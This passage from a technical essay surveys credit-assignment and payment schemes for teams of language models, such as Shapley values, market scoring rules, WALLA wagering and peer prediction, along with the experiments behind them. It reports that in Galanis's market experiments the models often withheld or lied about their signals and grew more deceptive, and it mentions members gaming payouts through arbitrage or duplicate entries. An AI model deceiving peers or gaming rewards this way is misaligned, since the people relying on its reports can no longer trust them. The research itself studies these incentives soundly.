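As with peer scores, the member can't affect the subtracted term, at least when members report independently. It therefore has the same incentive to help the group as under a shared reward, but it no longer gets credit for what the others would have achieved without it.

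Suppose five members vote on a question with two options, and the group scores 1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong and ½ for a tie. If three members are right and two are wrong, each right member earns ½, because removing one would leave a 2–2 tie and lower the group's score by ½. The wrong members earn 0, because removing either one would not change the result. If all five are right, nobody earns credit, because the group would still be right without any one of them.

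This focuses the reward on close votes, where a better report would help, but it leaves members without feedback most of the time. If each of the five is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the other four split evenly on only 15% of questions. On the remaining 85%, a member earns zero whether it is right or wrong.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, spreads the credit more widely. It imagines the members joining one at a time and averages each member's marginal contribution over all possible orders. With v(S) as the score of a group S, member i's value is

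φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that excludes i. The next table applies both rewards to the vote of five, counting a group with no members as a coin toss worth ½.

| Votes (right–wrong) | Marginal contribution of a right member | Marginal contribution of a wrong member | Shapley value of a right member | Shapley value of a wrong member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
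| 5–0 | 0 | – | 0.10 | – |
| 4–1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | −0.20 |
| 3–2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.30 |
| 2–3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.37 |

The Shapley values in each row add up to the group's score minus the ½ it would get from a coin toss. Marginal contributions don't always add up to that amount. In the 3–2 vote, they add up to 1.5. Right and wrong members also get different Shapley values in every mixed vote, even when no single member could have changed the result.

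In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values to train teams of language models, and argue that a member that duplicates another's work receives almost no reward. That would be true if members were rewarded for their marginal contributions, but the Shapley value gives interchangeable members equal shares. If ten agents all find the same mistake, and one would have been enough, each has a marginal contribution of zero but a Shapley value of one tenth of the benefit. The Shapley value therefore still rewards copying, though much less than individual scoring does.

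The Shapley value's main disadvantage is the amount of computation it requires. An exact calculation needs the score of every possible group, or 32 scores for five members and 512 for nine. If the members vote, the developer can get these scores by recounting the same answers, but if they build on one another's messages, each group may need a new run.

### What contribution rewards have gained

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that subtracting a term from a member's reward doesn't change the member's expected training update if the member can't influence that term. A marginal-contribution reward therefore pushes each member, on average, in the same direction as a shared reward, and it can't by itself lead a team out of a bad equilibrium. It is less noisy, however, because a shared reward also varies with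 the other members' luck.

They also analyze the shortcut of rewarding only the agent whose answer a router picks. Suppose there are two agents, both are right, and the router picks agent 1 with probability 0.8. Agent 1 then receives an average reward of 0.8, although the group would do just as well without it. This reward encourages agents to get picked, even if the group's answer is worse as a result.

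In the experiments, copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered GSM8K problems, and a router chose among their answers. With three agents, two contribution-based rewards raised test accuracy by 3.3 and 3.4 percentage points over seven runs, while the shared reward raised it by 4.6, but the differences were within the noise. With nine agents, members trained on a contribution reward beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At the best learning rate for each, the contribution reward gained 5.5 points more, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 20.0. The theory predicts this pattern, since noise from teammates grows with team size.

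The method needed no extra answers, because it estimated the reward the router would have received from the other agents' existing answers. But the nine-agent test used a router that picked agents at random. With a trained router that strongly favored some agents, an earlier version of the estimate was 15 times as noisy as the shared reward, although the exact contribution would have been less noisy.

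*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a system in which a planner delegates tasks to workers that can search the web and run code. To calculate a worker's credit, SHARP hides that worker's output and checks whether the team still gets the right answer. The method is named after the Shapley value but removes only one worker at a time, so it measures marginal contributions. SHARP adds this credit to a shared reward of equal weight and a small reward for valid tool use.

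Accuracy on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer, rose from 47.00% to 50.76%, or seven or eight more correct answers on a test set of 200 questions. The average over four benchmarks was 1.75 points higher than that of the best system without contribution credit. The extra runs nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% less text per question. Even after training, only 13% of calls to workers had a positive contribution, so credit is sparse here too, as it was in the five-member vote.

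Removing a member is also harder in a team than in a vote. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the same kind of credit to discourage free-riding, but can't apply it to the agent that writes the final answer, because without that agent there is no answer to score. It instead gives that agent a reward that combines the team's result with what the agent achieves alone.

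The remaining members may also behave differently when one is missing. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents each describe a region of an image and another agent combines their descriptions into a report. Rewarding the regional agents for their marginal contributions gave slightly worse clinical scores than a plain shared reward. The paper's explanation is that the combining agent had not learned to work with a description missing, so each agent's measured contribution depended partly on how well the combining agent handled its absence.

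## The case for paying members to improve the group's forecast

Calculating marginal contributions can take an extra run for each member. A market scoring rule avoids these runs by having members take turns updating a single shared forecast. A member that replaces the forecast receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's.

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, devised the rule to combine the strengths of scoring rules and betting markets. When forecasters are scored individually, somebody still has to merge their different answers. A betting market produces a single price but needs traders on both sides. If one person knows something about a question and the others know they are uninformed, nobody will bet against that person, so the price never reflects the information. Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor pays for improvements to the forecast, so a lone expert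 has a reason to report and a group ends up with one forecast.

### Payment for the change

In the logarithmic version, a forecast that gave probability r to the actual outcome scores b ln r, where b sets the scale. A member that changes this probability from r₀ to r₁ therefore receives b ln(r₁/r₀). Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, member A moves it to 0.7, and member B moves it to 0.9.

| Move | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
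|---|---|---|
| A: 0.5 to 0.7 | +0.336b | −0.511b |
| B: 0.7 to 0.9 | +0.251b | −1.099b |
| Both together | +0.588b | −1.609b |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rows because of rounding.)

As with peer scores, A can't affect the subtracted term, so it maximizes its expected payment by reporting honestly. If A believes the probability is 0.7, it expects to earn 0.082b by moving the forecast to 0.7 and only 0.054b by moving it to 0.8. A member that repeats the standing forecast earns nothing, whatever the outcome.

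Under the Alpha Score that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, ten agents that find the same mistake all get full credit, whereas under a market scoring rule only the first to correct it gets credit, because the other nine then have nothing left to correct.

The rule can also remove the double counting that individual scoring causes. Take again the nine members who each see one common signal and one private signal, all equally reliable, and whose estimates are scored by squared error. Let the standing estimate start at the common signal, with an error variance of 1. The first member averages that estimate with its private signal, which cuts the variance to 1/2. The standing estimate now combines two signals, so the second member gives it a weight of 2/3 and its own private signal a weight of 1/3, which cuts the variance to 1/3. If every member continues in this way, the ninth leaves an estimate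 that weights all ten signals equally and has a variance of 0.1, the lowest possible, compared with 0.278 for the average of nine honest reports.

Unlike individual scores, the payments also reward members for looking for evidence that the others lack. If the second member consults the source that the first already used, it can't improve the estimate and earns nothing. If it consults a new source, it expects to earn 1/2 − 1/3, or about 0.17.

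However, the payments depend heavily on the order in which members report. The first member expects to earn 0.5 and the ninth only 0.011, although their private signals are equally good. Each member is paid for what its report adds to the earlier ones. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all possible orders, so it would give each of the nine members 0.1.

### What the sponsor pays

When we add up the payments, every intermediate forecast appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancels. With T reports, the total is

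[s(r₁) − s(r₀)] + [s(r₂) − s(r₁)] + … + [s(r_T) − s(r_T₋₁)] = s(r_T) − s(r₀)

The members' rewards therefore add up to exactly the amount by which they improved the group's score. Their marginal contributions can add up to more than that, as in the 3–2 vote.

If the forecast starts at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most b ln(1/0.5) = b ln 2, or 0.693b, because the best possible final forecast gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. This limit holds however many members take part and however often they change the forecast. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, advises the sponsor to start the forecast at its own belief, which minimizes its expected loss and limits it to b times the entropy of the starting forecast. Starting at 0.9, for instance, limits the expected loss to 0.325b, though the sponsor could lose up to 2.303b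 if the unlikely outcome occurs.

Since a payment can be negative, members must be able to cover their losses. In the example, A would have to deposit 0.511b and B 1.099b. With two outcomes, a member with a small budget may be unable to move the forecast all the way to its belief, but it can still move the forecast in the right direction. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) shows that with more outcomes, no market scoring rule, under reasonable conditions, always moves the forecast straight toward the member's beliefs.

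The logarithmic rule suits groups whose members specialize. Suppose a member knows how likely rain on Tuesday is if it rains on Monday, but has no view about Monday. Under the logarithmic rule, the member can change that conditional probability without changing Monday's forecast, and Hanson proves that no other rule allows this in general. A joint forecast for three yes-or-no questions covers eight combinations of answers. If all eight start out equally likely, the sponsor's maximum loss is b ln 8, the same as the total for three separate forecasts. Large joint forecasts are hard to compute, because thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations.

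### The same rule as a market

Members can also trade shares with an automated market maker. Each "yes" share pays 1 if the event happens, and each "no" share pays 1 if it doesn't. If the market maker has sold q₁ yes shares and q₂ no shares, its cost function is

C(q₁, q₂) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b))

A trader pays the increase in C that its purchase causes. The price of a yes share is e^(q₁/b)/(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b)), and this price is the current forecast.

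With b set to 100 in the table above, A moves the price from 0.5 to 0.7 by buying 84.7 yes shares for 51.1, or about 0.60 each. If the event happens, the shares pay 84.7 and A makes a profit of 33.6. Otherwise, A loses the 51.1.

With b = 10, A could make the same move with a tenth of the money. A larger b makes the price harder to move and increases both the reward for a given correction and the sponsor's possible loss. If the developer uses the payments only as a training reward and members have no budgets, b just rescales the reward.

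### What the theory guarantees

Honest reporting is the best strategy for a member that reports once, maximizes its expected payment and has no other stake in the forecast. A member that can report again may gain by misleading the others first.

Even so, the forecast can approach the value that members would calculate if they pooled their information. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) studies members who take turns indefinitely and may plan ahead. It shows that whether the price must approach the pooled-information value depends on whether the "security", the contract they trade, is *separable*. A security is non-separable if, for some prior probabilities and some price v, every member's expectation of the security's value is v in every possible state, although its true value differs from v in at least one of those states. Otherwise it is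 separable.

A security that pays 1 if two coins match is non-separable. Suppose each of two members sees one fair coin. Either result leaves a member's probability of a match at 0.5, so neither has a reason to move the price from 0.5, even though their combined observations determine the answer. If the second coin is known to land heads 60% of the time, the first member would set the price at 0.6 after seeing heads and 0.4 after seeing tails, revealing its result to the other. The failure to combine their information therefore requires particular priors as well as a particular question.

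Ostrovsky proves that in every equilibrium, the price of a separable security converges to its value given all the members' pooled information. This holds for any starting price and any strictly proper scoring rule. Separable securities include those that pay in exactly one state and those whose value rises with the sum of the members' signals.

The proof uses a hypothetical observer who watches the price and updates its beliefs, which must eventually settle. If they settled while the security's value was still uncertain, separability implies that some member could expect to profit by moving the price. In equilibrium no member passes up such a profit indefinitely, so the uncertainty must disappear. A shared reward does not rule out uninformative equilibria in this way.

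The theorem assumes that members start from the same prior, are indifferent to risk and reason perfectly about one another. It also describes what happens in equilibrium, but Ostrovsky leaves open whether the basic game always has one. Other work has found the result fragile. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) note that small changes in the traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable, and they propose letting traders buy further signals. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that aggregation can fail for separable securities if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, and their experiment with prediction markets supported this finding.

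### Language models as traders

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models can do the reasoning that the theorem assumes. Three models traded in a fixed order on whether a fictional company's profits would exceed a threshold. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be either. Every model was told the rule linking the signals to the answer and which signals each trader could see. The security they traded was separable in all four versions of the task.

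| Version | Signals each trader sees | The answer is yes if | Actual signals | Prices after each trader's first turn, if all are honest and reason perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | One | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.5, 0 |
| Hard | One | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| Very hard | The two belonging to the others | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

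In the very hard version, traders have to learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees that signals 2 and 3 are yes and sets the price at 0.5, because the answer depends on signal 1. Everyone can now rule out that signals 2 and 3 are both no, because the price would then have been 0. The second trader sees that signals 1 and 3 are yes and leaves the price at 0.5. If signal 3 had been no, this trader would have known that signal 2 was yes and set the price at 0 or 1. The third trader sees that signals 1 and 2 are yes, can infer from the unchanged price that signal 3 is also yes, and should move the price to 0.

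In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. They formed twelve teams, eight of them with three copies of one model. Each trader had £1,000, and b was 100, as in Begin and colleagues' markets of identical models. A trader could therefore move the price from 0.5 to above 0.9999, so budgets hardly constrained the traders. The prompt also listed how far various trades would move the price, so that arithmetic would not hold them back. In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three uniform teams and one mixed one.

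The median January market gave the correct answer a probability of almost 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5 in the very hard version. The next table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the correct answer and the mean squared error of the final price. For comparison, the last column shows the squared error a plain average would have had if each member had reported the correct probability given only its own signals.

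| Version | Within 0.1, January | Within 0.1, April | Squared error, January | Squared error, April | Squared error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 0.085 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 0.195 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 0.346 | 0.294 | 0.563 |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.444 | 0.293 | 0.250 |

The January markets beat the plain average only in the hard version, while the April markets beat it in every version except the very hard one. The comparison somewhat favors the average, since weak models might not calculate their own probabilities correctly.

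The traders could get the perfect April result in the medium version without learning from one another, because the third trader always moves last and its own signal, no, settles the answer. The hard version has the same rules, but the third trader has to infer that both other signals are yes, and the April markets got close to the correct answer only about half the time.

In the very hard version, stronger models made mistakes that were less extreme, but they did not find the answer more often. The share of markets that ended more than 0.9 from the correct answer fell from 30.3% in January to 10.4% in April, while the share that ended within 0.1 of 0.5 rose from 37.6% to 66.0%. Galanis attributes the failures to the depth of reasoning required and notes that people in similar experiments rarely manage more than two steps. The task is a version of a well-known logic puzzle in which people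 must work out the color of their own hats from what the others say. The models could describe the puzzle when asked separately, but none appears to have recognized it in the market.

Each version used only one set of actual signals, so a team could do well through a bias that happened to point the right way. The weaker January teams drifted toward a price of about 0.75 in both the hard and very hard versions, although the correct prices were 1 and 0 respectively, so some of their apparent success in the hard version was probably luck.

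Galanis also varied the number of rounds (3, 6 or 9), the starting price (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), whether traders could post public comments, and whether the prompt told them to maximize their profit in the current round or over all rounds. None of these had a detectable average effect on accuracy. In the very hard version, though, the worst markets were less accurate when the starting price was closer to the truth. The experiment could have detected fairly small effects of comments on the average error, but only large effects of the instruction to plan ahead.

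The traders could have solved even the hardest version by stating their signals in the comments. But a trader that expects to move again may lose profit by revealing its signal, and the models often withheld their signals or lied about them, especially in the harder versions. In another 1,728 markets, Galanis told the traders the results of the first markets, but accuracy did not improve and the models became more deceptive.

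The payments tended to reward ability. Galanis measured ability with an index of benchmark scores, on which the January models ranged from 7 to 46. Each additional point raised a trader's profit by about £14, and each additional point in the team's average lowered it by about £11. But the average trader lost £46 because the final prices were often wrong. With perfect reasoning, it would have earned £25.

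A trader who reasons correctly can still lose money on a single question. In the hard version, the first trader sees a yes and should lower the price to 0.25, because the chance that all three signals are yes is then only one in four. All three are yes, so this trader loses £64 on average over the three starting prices. The same strategy is profitable across all possible signals, but a developer who used these payments to train or select models would need many questions to distinguish good reasoning from luck.

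## The case for letting members stake their own weight

Under a market scoring rule, a member's reward depends on when its turn comes. In a wagering mechanism, all members report at once, and each risks a stake on its own forecast. The larger the stake, the more the member gains or loses when the scores are compared. The aggregator can also use the stakes as weights, so that forecasts pᵢ with stakes wᵢ give the joint forecast Σwᵢpᵢ / Σwᵢ.

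A member that stakes its own weight can change it from one question to the next, and may have information the developer doesn't. It can raise its stake when it has just found the relevant document and stay out when it has found nothing. The hedge fund Numerai already weights its users' predictions by their stakes. It scores models without a stake but gives them no weight in its joint model.

### The weighted-score mechanism

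Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed the standard version, which needs no sponsor. Member i's net payout is

wᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the member's score, from 0 to 1, and s̄ is the stake-weighted average of all members' scores. In this example, the score is one minus the Brier score.

| Member | Forecast | Stake | Net payout if the event happens | Net payout if it doesn't |
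|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 40 | +6.30 | −11.70 |
| B | 0.6 | 20 | +0.15 | +3.15 |
| C | 0.3 | 20 | −6.45 | +8.55 |

The joint forecast is 0.675, compared with 0.6 for a plain average. Each column of payouts adds up to zero, so the members that forecast badly pay the ones that forecast well. No member can lose more than its stake.

A member's own score also enters the average s̄, so it counts toward the payout with a weight of 1 − wᵢ/W, where W is the total of all stakes. This weight is positive whenever someone else has a stake, so a member maximizes its expected payout by reporting honestly. Splitting a stake between several entries with the same forecast changes nothing, so a model gains no influence by entering copies of itself unless it also stakes more. The mechanism also satisfies normality, meaning that no member's expected payout rises when a rival's forecast improves. Lambert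 and colleagues prove that, apart from one adjustable factor, no other wagering mechanism combines all these properties while treating members alike.

### All or nothing

The weighted-score mechanism gives members no reason to choose a stake between zero and the maximum, which is a drawback if stakes serve as weights. A member that expects a positive payout always expects a larger one from a larger stake. Lambert and colleagues list this among the mechanism's advantages because it encourages people to bet. But a member that expects to beat the average slightly then stakes as much as one that expects to beat it easily, so the joint forecast becomes a plain average of the members that chose to enter.

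A second weakness is that the proof of honesty assumes members would not change their beliefs if they saw the others' reports. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of what can happen when they would. Three members bet on an event at even odds, and each can stake between 1 and 10 or stay out. The first knows nothing and stakes 1 for fun. The third knows the outcome and stakes 10. The second stakes 10 if it learns that the event won't happen, and otherwise stays out.

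The first member's score has a weight of 20/21 when the second member bets and 10/11 when it doesn't. The forecast therefore matters slightly more when the event doesn't happen, and the first member's best report is 49.4% instead of 50%. The distortion is small even with three members, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of members. Lambert and colleagues attribute it to the requirement that payouts sum to zero and say that every non-trivial wagering mechanism of this kind has the same problem.

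### A charge on large stakes

Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, drop that requirement. Their family of mechanisms, WALLA, pays a member

w(s − b − cw)

where w is its stake, s its score, b a baseline calculated only from the other members' forecasts and stakes, and c a positive constant. The last term is a charge that grows with the square of the stake.

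Let A be the member's expected advantage, the amount by which it expects its score to exceed the baseline. Its expected payout is wA − cw². The slope of this expression is A − 2cw, which is zero at

w = A/(2c)

If A is zero or negative, the best stake is zero. With A = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the best stake is 0.1, and the expected payout is 0.1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Staking 0.2 would reduce the expected payout to zero, because the charge would equal the gain. A member with twice the advantage should stake twice as much, so the stakes now reflect the size of each member's advantage, which the all-or-nothing stakes did not.

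With a strictly proper scoring rule, the same formula makes an honest report the member's best choice, whatever the others report or stake. As with peer scores, the member's forecast can't affect the terms subtracted from its score. This holds even if the member would change its mind on seeing the other reports, because the other members' stakes no longer affect how much its own score counts. It also holds if the member has chosen a bad stake, as long as the stake is above zero.

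Since payouts no longer add up to zero, the operator can lose money. If D is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, the loss on one question can't exceed D²/(4c), no matter how many members take part or how much they stake. With scores between 0 and 1 and c = 0.5, that limit is 0.5. A larger c lowers the limit and shrinks every member's best stake in the same proportion, so in theory it leaves the joint forecast unchanged.

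### Two baselines

Luo and colleagues offer two versions of b. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the other members' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of their stake-weighted average forecast.

Suppose two members with equal stakes forecast 0.2 and 0.8. Whether or not the event happens, one scores 0.96 and the other 0.36, so the WALLA I baseline is 0.66. A third member that reports 0.5 scores 0.75 in either case, which beats the baseline by 0.09. If c = 0.5, any stake below 0.18 earns a riskless profit. The 0.09 is the variance of the two forecasts, which is also the amount by which a group's squared error is lower than its members' average squared error. WALLA I rewards the third member for this difference even though that member has no information about the event and its report leaves the joint forecast at 0.5.

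Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, had found this opportunity in the weighted-score mechanism, where it arises whenever the other members disagree. They point out that it doesn't undermine honesty, because a member with a belief still expects to earn the most by reporting it. Members also can't see the others' forecasts in advance, but this is weaker protection among language models, since one model may be able to guess what a familiar rival will report.

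Under WALLA II, the baseline in this example is the score of a 0.5 forecast, so reporting 0.5 gains nothing. Any other report scores below the baseline for at least one outcome, so no report guarantees a profit. But WALLA II gives up normality, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Three members with equal stakes forecast 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the middle member believes its forecast. The table shows the middle member's expected advantage before and after the first member moves to 0.4, which is an improvement according to the middle member's forecast.

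| The other two forecasts | Expected advantage, WALLA I | Expected advantage, WALLA II |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |

Under WALLA II, the middle member gains when its rival improves because the errors of 0.1 and 0.7 no longer cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a mechanism with normality always offers a member a riskless profit when the others disagree. For an ensemble, giving up normality seems better than allowing that profit, since members have no reason to help one another under a rule where each member's improvement hurts the others.

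The charge on large stakes also brings back the incentive to enter twice. If the others' stakes total 1, the member with an advantage of 0.1 under WALLA I earns an expected 0.005 from a single stake of 0.1. Two entries with the same forecast and stakes of 0.05 each earn an expected 0.0070 together, because the charge on each is only a quarter as large. This matters on a platform that outsiders can join, but not where a developer controls the list of members.

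### What a stake leaves out

Under WALLA, a member's stake reflects how much better it expects to score than the others, which can differ from how much it would improve the joint forecast. Suppose three members estimate a number and are scored by squared error. Two always make the same error, with a variance of 1, and the third makes errors independent of theirs, with a variance of 1.5. The third expects to do worse than the others, so it stakes nothing and gets no weight. The joint forecast then has an error variance of 1, however the other two divide the weight. Giving the third a weight of 0.4 would reduce that variance to 0.6.

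WALLA II is even more demanding, because a member's own forecast has to beat the others' combined forecast. Among the nine members who each see one common and one private signal, an honest report has an error variance of 0.5, while the average of the other eight reports has 0.281. If those eight have equal stakes, the ninth will usually stake nothing. If all members are identical and see the same evidence, nobody has an advantage under either version, so nobody stakes anything and the aggregator has no weights to use.

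*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) similarly objects that the weighted-score mechanism rewards relative skill regardless of what a forecast is worth to the person using it, and proposes a variant that pays for improving the client's own forecast. Luo and colleagues accept that WALLA could end up picking a single model for each question, but they expect changes in models and questions to prevent this in practice.

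### Four models that learned to stake

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with Gemma-2-9B, Llama3.1-8B and two medical models, Llama3-Aloe-8B and BioMistral-7B. They left the models unchanged and gave each a small "wager network". This network computes a stake from the model's last-layer hidden state, the internal numbers the model produces from the question and any accompanying document.

Each network learns from its own payouts. If a member staked w and received a payout of π, then s − b = π/w + cw, which gives the stake that would have been best in hindsight. The network learns to predict that stake without access to the other members' forecasts, scores or stakes.

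The next table shows the accuracy of the joint answer. Confidence weighting gives more weight to a model whose probabilities are further from uniform. Centralized stacking trains one network on the hidden states of all the models, so it uses information that WALLA's aggregator lacks. The WALLA figures are for the first baseline, and the second gave similar results.

| Test | Plain average | Confidence weights | Centralized stacking | WALLA I |
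|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (biomedical research), four copies of Aloe, one with the relevant abstract | 71.66% | 79.23% | 87.76% | 87.00% |
| PubMedQA, four different models, one with the relevant abstract | 76.46% | 77.25% | 84.82% | 82.11% |
| The same, with an irrelevant abstract for another model | 74.60% | 71.40% | 84.38% | 81.15% |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), four different models | 76.45% | 74.42% | 82.66% | 81.17% |
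| MMLU, four different models | 85.15% | 86.58% | 87.09% | 86.78% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science), four different models | 87.39% | 89.22% | 90.35% | 89.89% |

WALLA beat the plain average and confidence weights on all six tests. Luo and colleagues say it matches centralized methods, but stacking beat it on all six, by 0.3 to 3.2 points. WALLA beat the best single model on MedMCQA (79.77%) but did slightly worse on MMLU (87.18%) and ARC-Challenge (90.43%). Its largest gain over the plain average came when one of four identical copies had the abstract, the case where a member's private knowledge should matter most.

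The forecasting test, BayesX, uses artificial questions on which a model without evidence should give a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. One copy of Gemma received evidence that tended to move the correct probability toward 0.5, so the best-informed copy looked the least confident. With four copies, WALLA's joint forecast missed the correct probability by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.33 for the plain average, 0.44 for confidence weights and 0.06 for stacking. With twelve copies, WALLA's average miss grew to 0.24 and stacking's to 0.08. The informed copy always had the largest stake, so the smaller stakes of the other eleven must have pulled the forecast away from the correct probability.

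The training method may cause members to stake too much. Suppose the correct probability is 0.5, an uninformed copy predicts 0.9, and its baseline is the informed copy's score of 0.75. The uninformed copy scores 0.99 half the time and 0.19 the other half, so its expected advantage is −0.16 and it should stake nothing. In hindsight, however, its best stake was 0.24 when it scored 0.99 and zero when it scored 0.19. A network trained to predict the hindsight stake will settle on the average, 0.12. Luo and colleagues note that their training objective encourages members to keep participating, but by their own theorem such stakes are too high.

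The payouts also suggest that members staked too much. On MMLU, all four models lost on average, although the losses of Gemma and Llama were within the noise. They could have avoided losses by staking nothing. Overconfidence can worsen the problem by making a model overestimate its advantage. When Luo and colleagues corrected the calibration of all four models, WALLA's accuracy rose to 82.53% on MedMCQA and from 82.11% to 86.18% on PubMedQA with one abstract. They didn't report results for stacking with the same correction.

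The experiments used fixed forecasts from the models, so they can't show whether WALLA's payouts would keep a model honest during training. The only evidence that the payouts would do so is the proof. Luo and colleagues also didn't train any member to attack the scheme by seeking riskless profits, entering twice or coordinating its reports with others.

### Stakes from a prompt

A developer who can't read a model's hidden states can ask it how much it would stake on its answer. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) argues that this gives other software a number to use, whereas verbal hedging would be ambiguous.

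Models differ widely in how they choose their stakes. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models bet on football matches. Grok's stakes rose with its confidence (a correlation of 0.85), while Claude's tended to fall (−0.20) because it staked most on unlikely results that it thought the market had underpriced. WALLA's formula can also call for a large stake on an uncertain forecast, if the member expects the others to do much worse. But Claude's bets against the market tended to lose, and only Claude ended with a net loss.

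## The case for paying for informative agreement

Individual scores, group rewards, markets and wagers all eventually require the correct answer. For some questions the answer never becomes known, and for others it costs too much to find, as when a website has thousands of posts to check for misinformation. In either case, the developer can compare a member's report only with the other members' reports.

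The simplest scheme pays two members when they give the same answer, but this encourages each to guess what the other will say. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" on 10% of questions, and each member's evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. Because yes is rare, a member whose evidence points to yes should expect only a 38% chance that the other will say yes. It earns more by saying no, so the group never receives the evidence for unusual answers.

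Honest reports still carry information about one another because they all depend on the same truth. In this example, a yes from one member raises the chance of a yes from the other from 26% to 38%. Peer prediction rewards that increase instead of the agreement itself.

### One question at a time

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005. A member gives only its answer. The scheme converts that answer into a forecast of a peer's answer, then applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast.

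Suppose yes and no are equally common, and each member is again right 80% of the time. If one member sees yes, its peer also sees yes with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Answering yes therefore counts as a forecast of 0.68 that the peer will say yes, and answering no counts as a forecast of 0.32. If the score is one minus the Brier score and the peer is honest, a member that saw yes has an expected score of 0.78 if it says yes and 0.65 if it says no.

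To calculate the 0.68, the developer must know how the members' evidence is correlated. Honesty also earns less than the uninformative equilibrium in which both members always say yes. There, each forecast of 0.68 is scored against a yes, so both members earn 0.90. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Jurca and Faltings that any scheme that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium with higher rewards, if there are two members, one yes-or-no question and no reports beyond the answers. A later variant for larger groups gives honesty the highest reward of any equilibrium, but *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that it still requires full knowledge of the members' shared prior.

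*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing this knowledge, which are to ask the members for it or to use many questions. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks the members. Each one gives its own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer k then earns

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of members who gave it and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the predicted shares. A second score rewards accurate predictions. If 40% of members say yes when the typical prediction was 25%, yes earns ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while no earns ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, although most members said no.

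Honest answers have a higher expected score because members with different evidence make different predictions. In the balanced example, a member that saw yes predicts that 68% of the others will say yes, and one that saw no predicts 32%. The average prediction lies between the two, so a member that saw yes predicts a larger share of yes answers than the average. In a very large group, its expected score on this part is 0.13 if it says yes and −0.43 if it says no.

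The developer no longer has to know the correlations, but the members must share a prior and be able to predict one another, as they must for pivoting. The guarantee also requires the number of members to grow without limit. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) reports that a later version works for small groups but gives its highest possible reward when everyone blindly repeats the same answer.

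### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use many questions instead. They wanted a way to pay online workers, who could save effort by giving every item the same label. On a single question, the developer can't tell whether two members agree because both examined the evidence or because both always say yes. With several questions, the developer can measure how often they would agree anyway. In the simplest version, a member earns 1 if it agrees with a peer on a shared question, and loses 1 if its answer to a second question matches the peer's answer to a third.

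In the balanced example, two honest members agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of pairs of unrelated questions, so each earns an average reward of 0.18 per question. A member that always says yes matches an honest peer half the time in both cases, so its average reward is 0. If both members always say yes, they agree every time in both cases, so the reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

The table gives the first member's expected reward under each scheme.

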